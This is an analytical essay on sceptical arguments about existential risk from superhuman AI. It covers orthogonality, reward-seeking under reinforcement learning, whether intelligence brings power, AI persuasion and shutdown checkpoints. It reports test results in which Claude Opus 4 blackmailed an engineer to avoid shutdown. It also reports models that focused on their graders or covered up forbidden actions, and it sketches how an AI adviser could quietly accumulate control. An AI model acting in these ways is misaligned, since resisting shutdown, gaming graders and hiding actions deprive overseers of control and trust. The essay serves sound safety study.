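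The late snapshot had the information that its developers preferred honesty, but it usually acted against that preference. This supports the reply to Pinker, but only for a narrow range of cases. Companies do not release models without safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Reinforcement learning also does not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

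### Whether a wiser mind would be a better one

A more ambitious objection is that a mind far wiser than ours would see that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal. The orthogonality thesis denies that this must happen, because it holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures the two as "orthogonal axes" that can vary independently. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats the thesis as the cornerstone of Bostrom's argument.

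The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenged it in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the case for risk to two premises:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon object that the argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI changes the meaning of "intelligence" between its premises. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities, which includes ethical reasoning. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They look for a version of the argument that uses one meaning throughout, and tentatively conclude that none works.

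Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at Go. Proponents readily imagine it reasoning that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why it would not also realise that killing people is bad and that keeping promises is better than breaking them. A machine capable of only the first kind of thought seems arbitrarily limited.

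The mathematician Olle Häggström denies that there is a gap. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he points out that a machine can consider a proposition without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement that killing people is bad, other things being equal, is false, and a superintelligence would reject it for that reason.

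Häggström also explains why a machine that reflects on its goal would usually keep it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and while it deliberates, its goal is still to make paperclips. It therefore compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal nearly always leads to more.

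Sometimes, though, an AI would have reason to change its own goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use such bargains to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The bargains refute the strong version, that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, but not the weak version, that each combination is possible in some environment.

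Häggström's reply works for a machine that judges everything by one clear final goal. People do not seem to have such a goal. Häggström suggests that our readiness to try out new goals is a sign of confusion rather than superior intelligence. But models trained on human writing may well inherit the same confusion, and reflection could change their goals, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon's objection is more plausible for such systems than for the paperclip maximiser, although it no longer gives any assurance about where the changes would lead.

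Moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, can reply that "bad" does not mean "bad for winning at Go". But moral realism protects us only if the machine discovers the moral truth, the discovery moves it to act, and the resulting acts are good for us. Many philosophers doubt that moral knowledge moves everyone who has it. A Go machine could accept that killing everyone would reduce the world's happiness and still not care. And if morality requires the greatest possible total of happiness, a machine that did care might replace us with beings that are easier to make happy.

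Häggström leaves open whether moral realism is true. Even if it is false, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible. It rules out the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, but a sceptic can accept the thesis and still expect training to produce decent goals.

### Values on which people disagree

Another objection is that humans share no single set of values, so it makes no sense to demand that AI share them. People disagree about religion, liberty, animals and much else, and knowing exactly what everyone wants would not always resolve the disagreement. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy a machine chose, a majority would prefer a different one.

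An individual's values are also hard to identify. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes what people tell a machine to do from what they intend, what their behaviour shows they prefer, what they would want if rational and informed, and what is in their interest. A smoker's instructions, preferences and interests may all conflict.

Human disagreement about values is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give a machine permanent authority over the world, but avoiding an existential catastrophe requires much less agreement. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive and to keep the ability to change course. A superintelligence that respected those two wishes would meet the minimum needed to avoid such a catastrophe, whatever its views on taxes or the treatment of animals.

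In the *Moral Machine* experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents around the world tended to spare people over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, but the strength of other preferences, such as sparing the young, varied by region.

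Disagreement about human values does not make a superhuman AI safer. Someone still has to choose what to train it for, and at present AI companies do. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing how it wants Claude to behave. Citizens have good reason to object to companies making this choice, even if the training works perfectly.

### Trial and error

LeCun's main argument is about engineering. In 2024 he said that worrying about how to control superhuman AI was like demanding in 1925 that someone urgently work out how to make jet airliners safe. Nobody could have done so before the jet engine existed. Airliners became extremely safe through decades of refinement, without any special theory of safety. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way, with machines that choose actions by minimising built-in cost functions, some of which serve as guardrails.

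Aviation is a good example of learning from failure. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue. Everyone who needed to learn from the crashes was still alive, and later aircraft had stronger cabins.

AI companies already work by trial and error. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff noticed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to write new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A sceptic can fairly count this as a success for trial and error. But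 the tests should have caught the failures before staff used the model, and OpenAI could recover because the failures were small.

Proponents fear that a system might behave well while people can correct it, and that its decisive fault might appear only once they no longer can. LeCun can answer that weaker systems will misbehave first, as they have throughout 2026, and that these failures will serve as a warning. The two sides would then disagree about whether engineers will remove the cause of the early failures or only the behaviour they happened to see.

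Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic than most. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. They argue that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, since developers can read and change every connection in the network, copy it and rerun its experiences. Most children grow up to be decent even without that degree of control. Belrose and Pope also argue that training adjusts the whole network towards whatever behaviour scores well, which leaves little room for a hidden aim. Because human writing is full of moral judgements, they think a model should learn human values early, before it could plan a deception.

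The comparison with parents leaves out evolution, which has already done much to shape a child's values by giving every child a human brain. Having access to every connection also doesn't mean understanding what the connections do. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models long aimed to understand them fully, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

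The point about scores can be used against Belrose and Pope. A grader can judge only the information it receives, so it can make mistakes. A model that does what the grader rewards scores the same as one that does what its developers want when the grader is right, and higher when the grader is wrong. Training therefore favours the model that does what the grader rewards.

Variety in training could make this worse. Suppose, as a simplification, that training makes 1,000 adjustments, each raising the odds of every habit that helped by 2 per cent. In a single environment, a local trick and the general habit of working out what the grader rewards both become about 400 million times more likely, so whichever was more likely at the start stays ahead. If the adjustments are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced 100 times and becomes about seven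 times more likely. The general habit is still reinforced all 1,000 times, and would overtake the trick even if it started out a million times less likely.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking win, however rare it is at first. Teun van der Weij and colleagues make a similar prediction in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. For a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work everywhere. Seeking reward is one such strategy, and honesty is another if the graders reliably reward it. The practical question is how often graders make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

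### Experiments on teaching values

The strongest recent evidence for the optimists comes from Anthropic. Researchers had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of older models. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

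| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

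Training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour achieved little until the examples included good reasons for it. The last row is more surprising, because in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet the training carried over to cases in which the AI itself had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

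In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results fit Belrose and Pope's view that a little training can shape values widely. In the same work, however, training on dilemmas similar to the test nearly removed the bad behaviour there but did not improve results on a broader audit. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, notes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models trained in other ways,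 a difference the blackmail test did not detect.

OpenAI has a comparable result. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. Reinforcement learning produced these gains, although the same method made o3 more attentive to its grader.

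Outside researchers have partly confirmed this. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on a small open model from OpenAI, using their own training data because OpenAI's was not public. The effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspect their data was not good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

Anthropic's researchers do not consider the problem solved. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which is the kind of pressure Højmark's team studied. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some kinds of training carry over very well, but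 researchers can't yet reliably predict which ones and usually find out by trying them.

### From present models to superhuman ones

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average person would, he would probably choose Claude. He is still very worried about future systems, and there are good reasons to judge them separately from current ones.

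Tests on current models can refute sweeping claims. The blackmail results refute the claim that a model trained to be helpful will never act against its operators to avoid being shut down, and the advice experiment refutes the claim that training can only teach a model to pass the test it trained on. Tests can also reveal trends, which are currently mixed. Blackmail has disappeared over successive Claude models, while o3 attended more to the grader as its training went on.

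Tests are much worse at showing that a system is safe. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.1 per cent of the time, provided that the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. For superhuman AI, getting a fair sample is the harder problem, because the most important situation is one in which the system really could take control, and nobody can safely create that situation to test it.

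A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its written reasoning would not always reveal this. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading. In about 5 per cent of these episodes, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity still detected signs that the model was aware of the grader. Such monitors may eventually let researchers check a model's motives more directly, but researchers would have to show that the monitors still work on superhuman systems.

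None of this shows that a superhuman AI would be hostile. Good behaviour in present models is some evidence that their successors will behave well, especially if developers build them in similar ways and improve them in small steps. This evidence weakens as the training changes and the systems gain abilities that no tested model had. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem", and that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. LeCun is confident of a solution but expects it to come with machines that nobody has built. They disagree about how hard the work will be, but neither claims to have a reliable method now.

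## Whether greater intelligence would bring the power to do lasting harm

If nobody can yet guarantee what a superhuman AI would want, our safety may depend on what it could do. Many sceptics think it could do much less than proponents fear. Their objection is the title of a 2026 Ezra Klein Show podcast interview with Arvind Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The most intelligent people in a country rarely govern it, and those who do act through officials, soldiers, laws and budgets. A superhuman AI would need similar means, and people could refuse to provide them.

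### Capability and power

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor developed this objection most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they do of other tools, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity as a normal technology.

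Narayanan separates capability, what a system is able to do, from power, what it can bring about in the world. In a 2025 interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he said that an AI's power depends on both the system and its surroundings, and that people control those surroundings. A model that could run an electricity grid has no power over one until an operator connects it and lets it act without approval. Proponents often assume that power will follow capability, so they concentrate on giving AI good goals. Narayanan would instead intervene after AI becomes more capable but before people decide to put it in charge.

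This position rests partly on the claim that adoption is slow. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Better models do little to speed up the later stages. A 2025 guide in the two men's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

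The guide also claims that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An organisation can restrict the data and machines a system can reach, monitor its actions and require a person to approve important ones. Because these limits lie outside the system, it can't remove them merely by improving its own design.

Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI slowly, but this gives less protection than it seems to, because a catastrophe could happen before the average organisation has adopted it. AI companies adopt their own models fastest, and by September 2026 OpenAI's agents were doing about three workdays for every human one. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use highly capable systems and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its system under control. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is only about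 37 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that one failure need not be a catastrophe if everyone else's defences hold. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. They write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", so this protection depends partly on reforms that nobody has yet carried out.

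Proponents' main reply is that people will hand over power willingly, because AI is most useful when nobody has to check its work. A company that has a person approve every decision must pay that person and wait for the answer. A rival that drops the approvals is faster and cheaper, and mistakes will seldom harm it if the AI seldom makes them. The better AI becomes, the more a company gives up by keeping people in charge. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to wear down the barriers to adoption.

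Narayanan thinks that market incentives also discourage unsupervised AI, since companies pay for accidents, and that regulation should strengthen those incentives. But he agrees with proponents about what happens if this fails, and calls tinkering with the technical alignment of AI systems that already have enormous power "a fool's errand". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether institutions will stop before AI systems have that much power.

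### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Hanania's objection would apply even to an AI that people had given some freedom to act. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (February 2023), he argued that extra intelligence stops helping when a problem is too easy or too hard. Understanding 5 × 5 doesn't take a genius, and no adviser, however clever, could get Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania suspects that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help.

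Hanania argued that world domination is a hard problem for an AI. A Go program can practise on a computer because the simulated game is identical to the real one. Nobody has a comparable simulation of world politics, and an AI would need control of the world to test one properly. It could instead advance step by step, but each step would be harder than the last. An AI that fooled a few engineers might still be unable to take over a state, and delay would give people and other AIs time to respond. Hanania said his confidence in this argument was "pretty low".

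The argument is right that some goals are out of reach, but a problem's difficulty depends on the available tools. In 1900 no one, however intelligent, could have destroyed a city with a single bomb. By 1945 physicists and engineers had made it possible. Comparing people with IQs of 120 and 160 who use the same tools tells us little about an AI that could invent new ones.

Hanania's readers raised a more damaging objection, which he published with his answers. They argued that killing people is easier than controlling them. A president who orders a nuclear strike, for example, does not need a model of the millions of people it will kill. Hanania called these the most important comments and accepted that focusing on the complexity of society was the wrong way to approach the question.

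Other readers pointed out that an AI differs from one clever person because it can think fast and run many copies of itself. If 10,000 copies worked round the clock at ten times human speed, they would do the equivalent of 300,000 eight-hour workdays every day. That is closer to the output of a large organisation than to that of one person, and large organisations have power. The copies would still need computer chips, though, and whoever owned the chips could limit the copies.

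Hanania ended up with a weaker claim. He thought Pinker's point that science has to wait for experiments was a better version of his own argument, but concluded that this wait would only delay the danger "a bit" and allow more time for work on alignment.

### An adviser with no formal authority

A human example shows what lies between intelligence and control. Imagine a brilliant economist who advises a finance minister but cannot sign a document, spend money or give an order. To gain control of the ministry, the adviser would need:

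- access, so that the minister asks for advice on the decisions that matter
- trust, so that the minister stops checking the advice
- a monopoly, so that nobody else offers a competing view
- people or machines that carry out the adviser's wishes without asking the minister
- security, so that dismissing the adviser would be too costly or would come too late.

Few human advisers get this far, because they have rivals, can attend only one meeting at a time, and usually need many steps to carry out their plans. Suppose the minister checks one recommendation in twenty at random and always recognises a harmful one when checking it. A single harmful recommendation has a 95 per cent chance of getting through, but a plan that needs fifty of them has only an 8 per cent chance. Random checks therefore work well against a slow accumulation of power but poorly against a single decisive act. They also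 fail if the minister can't understand the advice well enough to see the harm.

An AI adviser could meet several of these conditions without trying to. Officials would trust it because of its good record. If the central bank, the opposition and the newspapers all consulted the same model, a second opinion would come from the same source as the first. Officials might let it make payments directly to save time. After ten years the ministry might have nobody left who could do the work without it. Each decision could be sensible for the person who made it, and the AI would not have to outwit anyone.

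But the minister could prevent each of these steps, for example by consulting a competing system, keeping payments under human control and training staff to manage without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such precautions in general terms. These work only if ministers keep them up even when the AI's advice is excellent and the effort seems a waste of money.

### Persuasion and hacking

An AI without such access might get it by persuading people, which requires no body. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The best test so far measured a related skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and measured how much they agreed with the policy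 before and after.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This result does not refute the prediction, because many people are glad to donate even though it costs them money.

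The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. This result supports the reply that a fast machine differs from a clever person. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because a simple external rule removed the AI's lead.

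In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, then assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that question alone. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

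The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity. Although the researchers chose a topic with many natural openings and later added prompts about economics to the home page, 40 per cent of the people assigned to the covert version never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the difference, because a few passing remarks are also much weaker than a sustained argument. On the study's broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If it came entirely from the 60 per cent who did encounter the subject, their views moved by about 0.06 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

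These results make it less likely that a chatbot could secretly convert a whole electorate. They are less reassuring about the finance minister, who asks the AI about the decision it might try to influence. An AI seeking power might need to persuade only a few such people, in conversations they start.

Hacking needs no body either, and it doesn't depend on anyone's consent. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The same ability helps defenders, who can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly organisations install repairs, so slow institutions are a weakness here.

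### Checkpoints and the off-switch

Some sceptics accept that a superintelligence might gain power but expect people to stop it before it does. Pinker argues briefly in *Enlightenment Now* that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we should not build one. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue at greater length that AI depends on people for energy, chips and repairs, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would want to preserve us. They add that it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then.

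Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
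2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues see little hope in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is built. It could earn money, manipulate people or break into computer systems instead of waiting for permission, and it would foresee attempts to shut it down. They see more hope in the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. They doubt that people will, because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

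The verdict on the later checkpoints relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Being better than people at every cognitive task does not automatically bring money or access, and the sceptics dispute whether it would. Even if we set that dispute aside, the argument has a weakness, because the checkpoints can fail together. If each of five has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous AI, all five fail only about once in 3,000 cases. If they all depend on people recognising the danger, and people have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, all five fail in one case in five.

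An AI's dependence on people is also less reassuring than Richards and colleagues suggest. A farmer who depends on cattle keeps them alive but still controls them. Similarly, an AI that needed human workers would have a reason to preserve them, but not to obey them. A permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

The off-switch is the best-known checkpoint. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to destroy them and turn the computers off. Today people can usually do both, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its misbehaving internal model. Switching a system off works when people notice the problem in time, somebody has the authority to act, and society can manage without the system. These conditions become harder to meet as AI grows more capable and useful. A country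 can switch off a faulty chatbot with almost no disruption, but it would hesitate to switch off the system that runs its hospitals and payments, especially on suspicion alone. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

### The argument that the danger lies in people

Schmidt's later worry points to another objection, that the real danger is human stupidity, carelessness and malice. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Argument from Human Frailty:

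1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. We already have other good reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI can be reduced in this way, but reject the conclusion. They doubt that every risk requires a human failing, since researchers working separately might each act reasonably and still together produce something dangerous. A defender can call the researchers' lack of coordination a frailty too, but then every technological disaster involves frailty and the first premise is uninformative. We may also have to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter, and people may be unable to overcome them well enough.

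The Comet crashes show the problem with the last step. Even if we blame them on human ignorance, the remedy was still to study metal fatigue. Likewise, we need to understand what makes an AI dangerous, even if people are to blame for building or trusting it.

### Harms ruled out and harms delayed

The claim that intelligence is not power has different consequences for different harms.

| Possible harm | Effect of the objection |
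|---|---|
| An AI with no money, allies or access to other systems takes over the world within days | Practically rules it out |
| An AI controls humanity by predicting society in detail | Rules it out |
| People gradually give AI so much authority that they can't take it back | Delays it |
| An AI no longer needs people, because machines run the mines, power stations and chip factories | Delays it, probably by decades |
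| An AI attacks computer systems that are already connected, or helps someone make a weapon | Neither, since this depends on existing access and defences |

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to rule out the delayed harms for ever. They expect economic and social transformation to take decades, and when they ask what might follow the world they describe, they answer, "We do not know." Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement could change everything at once. In his group's first test of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

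A delay of decades would be valuable, and it weakens the case for emergency measures. But the same slowness also delays the defences against AI. The newsletter's example of an institution that resists change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. If governments take as long to decide what AI may control, companies will make many of those decisions first.

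## The charge that the worry is science fiction

Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, and many other critics call it science fiction. They may mean that the scenario resembles a film, that it is too extraordinary to believe on present evidence, that it depends on a long chain of guesses, or that talking about it distracts people from the harm AI already does. These claims need different answers. Neither the resemblance to a film nor the distraction from present harms shows that the scenario is false or unlikely.

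### Resemblance to films and novels

The worry does resemble science fiction. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers kill every human but one. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, acknowledged in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) that the computer that takes over the world is "a staple scifi trope". He added that so many people took the danger seriously that he had to take them seriously, and went on to examine the premises of Bostrom's argument.

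Resemblance to science fiction would be evidence against the risk only if people were more likely to write about rebellious machines in a world where AI is safe than in one where it is dangerous. But people wrote these stories long before anyone could build such a machine, so the stories would exist in either world. Fiction also has a mixed record of predicting the future. H. G. Wells described a Martian invasion in 1898, but he also described "atomic bombs" in 1914, nineteen years before the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine.

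Hanania makes a better argument in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. We can dismiss most science fiction as a forecast without knowing exactly where each story goes wrong, so the burden of proof is on anyone with an elaborate story. A reader replied that the future "will be science-fictional either way", but Hanania is right about elaborate stories. Every added detail makes a story less likely, although it may make the story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. People gave the earthquake version higher estimates, although an earthquake in California is only one way such a flood could happen.

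Under the heading "Really? Really?", Pinker's November essay quotes the extinction scene from *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, sets them off with a chemical spray and hunts down the survivors with drones. That exact sequence is extremely unlikely, but so is any exact sequence in which AI turns out well. A beginner playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which move will decide the game. Ridiculing the details therefore does not weaken the broader claim, though readers who find the scene gripping may believe that claim more strongly than the evidence warrants.

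Fiction can mislead people in other ways. A film needs a villain with a motive and heroes who have a chance, so its robots hate people and lose battles. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories about AI come from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. One said that Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books contain "wonderful stories", which make the subject easy to talk about, but that these stories do not necessarily describe the greatest risk.

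Contempt can distort judgement in the opposite direction. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled" by their recommendation. The engineers' managers then overruled them, and all seven crew members died.

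### Extraordinary claims and failed prophecies

Williams's "default scepticism" is a careful version of the claim that the scenario is too extraordinary. He directs it at what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which holds that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He argues that this would be the largest and fastest change in human history, and that because such changes are rare, we should think it unlikely before looking at the specific evidence.

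If a claim has a low prior probability, we need more evidence to believe it, but the low prior doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose we start at 1 in 1,000 and then find evidence that is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability rises to about 5 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true raises it to about 50 per cent.

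Default scepticism also counts mainly against the words "few years", "quickly" and "very soon", but the timing premise allows decades. The same instinct has misled people in recent forecasts about AI. Expert forecasters, for example, nearly ruled out AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Sceptics can also point to a long record of failed prophecies. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) begins with Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, who told the English in 1014 that "this world is in haste, and it is nearing the end". Viking armies had overrun much of the country, and the king had fled. The world did not end, although a Danish king ruled England two years later.

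Warnings about new technologies that specialists issued, or took seriously enough to investigate, are a better comparison than religious prophecies like Wulfstan's. The prophecies relied on divine judgement, and the prophets had no special knowledge of any physical danger. Most did not predict extinction. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone believed humanity to be indestructible.

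| Warning | Why no global catastrophe followed |
|---|---|
| The first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire (1940s) | Physicists calculated that the reaction would not sustain itself |
| Genetically engineered microbes might spread disease (1970s) | Biologists paused some experiments and agreed safety rules, and the danger proved smaller than they had feared |
| A particle collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth (2008) | Cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm |
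| Nuclear war might destroy civilisation (since 1945) | Deterrence, diplomacy and, in several near misses, luck |

These warnings are of different kinds. Physicists could rule out the danger from the atomic test and the collider in advance. Cegłowski notes that the bomb's designers could trust their calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superhuman AI would do. In the other two cases, people took precautions, and the danger of nuclear war still exists.

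The record is also very short. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has failed to happen in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. That is about 17 per cent after four trials and 10 per cent after eight. The figures themselves mean little, because the rule starts by treating every probability as equally likely, which favours the pessimists. But they illustrate that a handful of cases is weak evidence.

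Counting failed predictions of extinction has a further problem, because nobody survives to record one that came true. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face ten dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. About 349 planets survive all ten. Their historians count ten failed warnings out of ten, as do historians on planets where the dangers were imaginary. Some philosophers conclude that such a record is worthless as evidence. Others reply that it is some evidence of being on a safe planet, since all the safe planets still have historians and only about a third of the dangerous ones do. Even on that view, the record multiplies the odds of being on a safe planet by only about three.

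Disasters short of human extinction leave survivors, so we can check past warnings about them, and the record is mixed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 were right.

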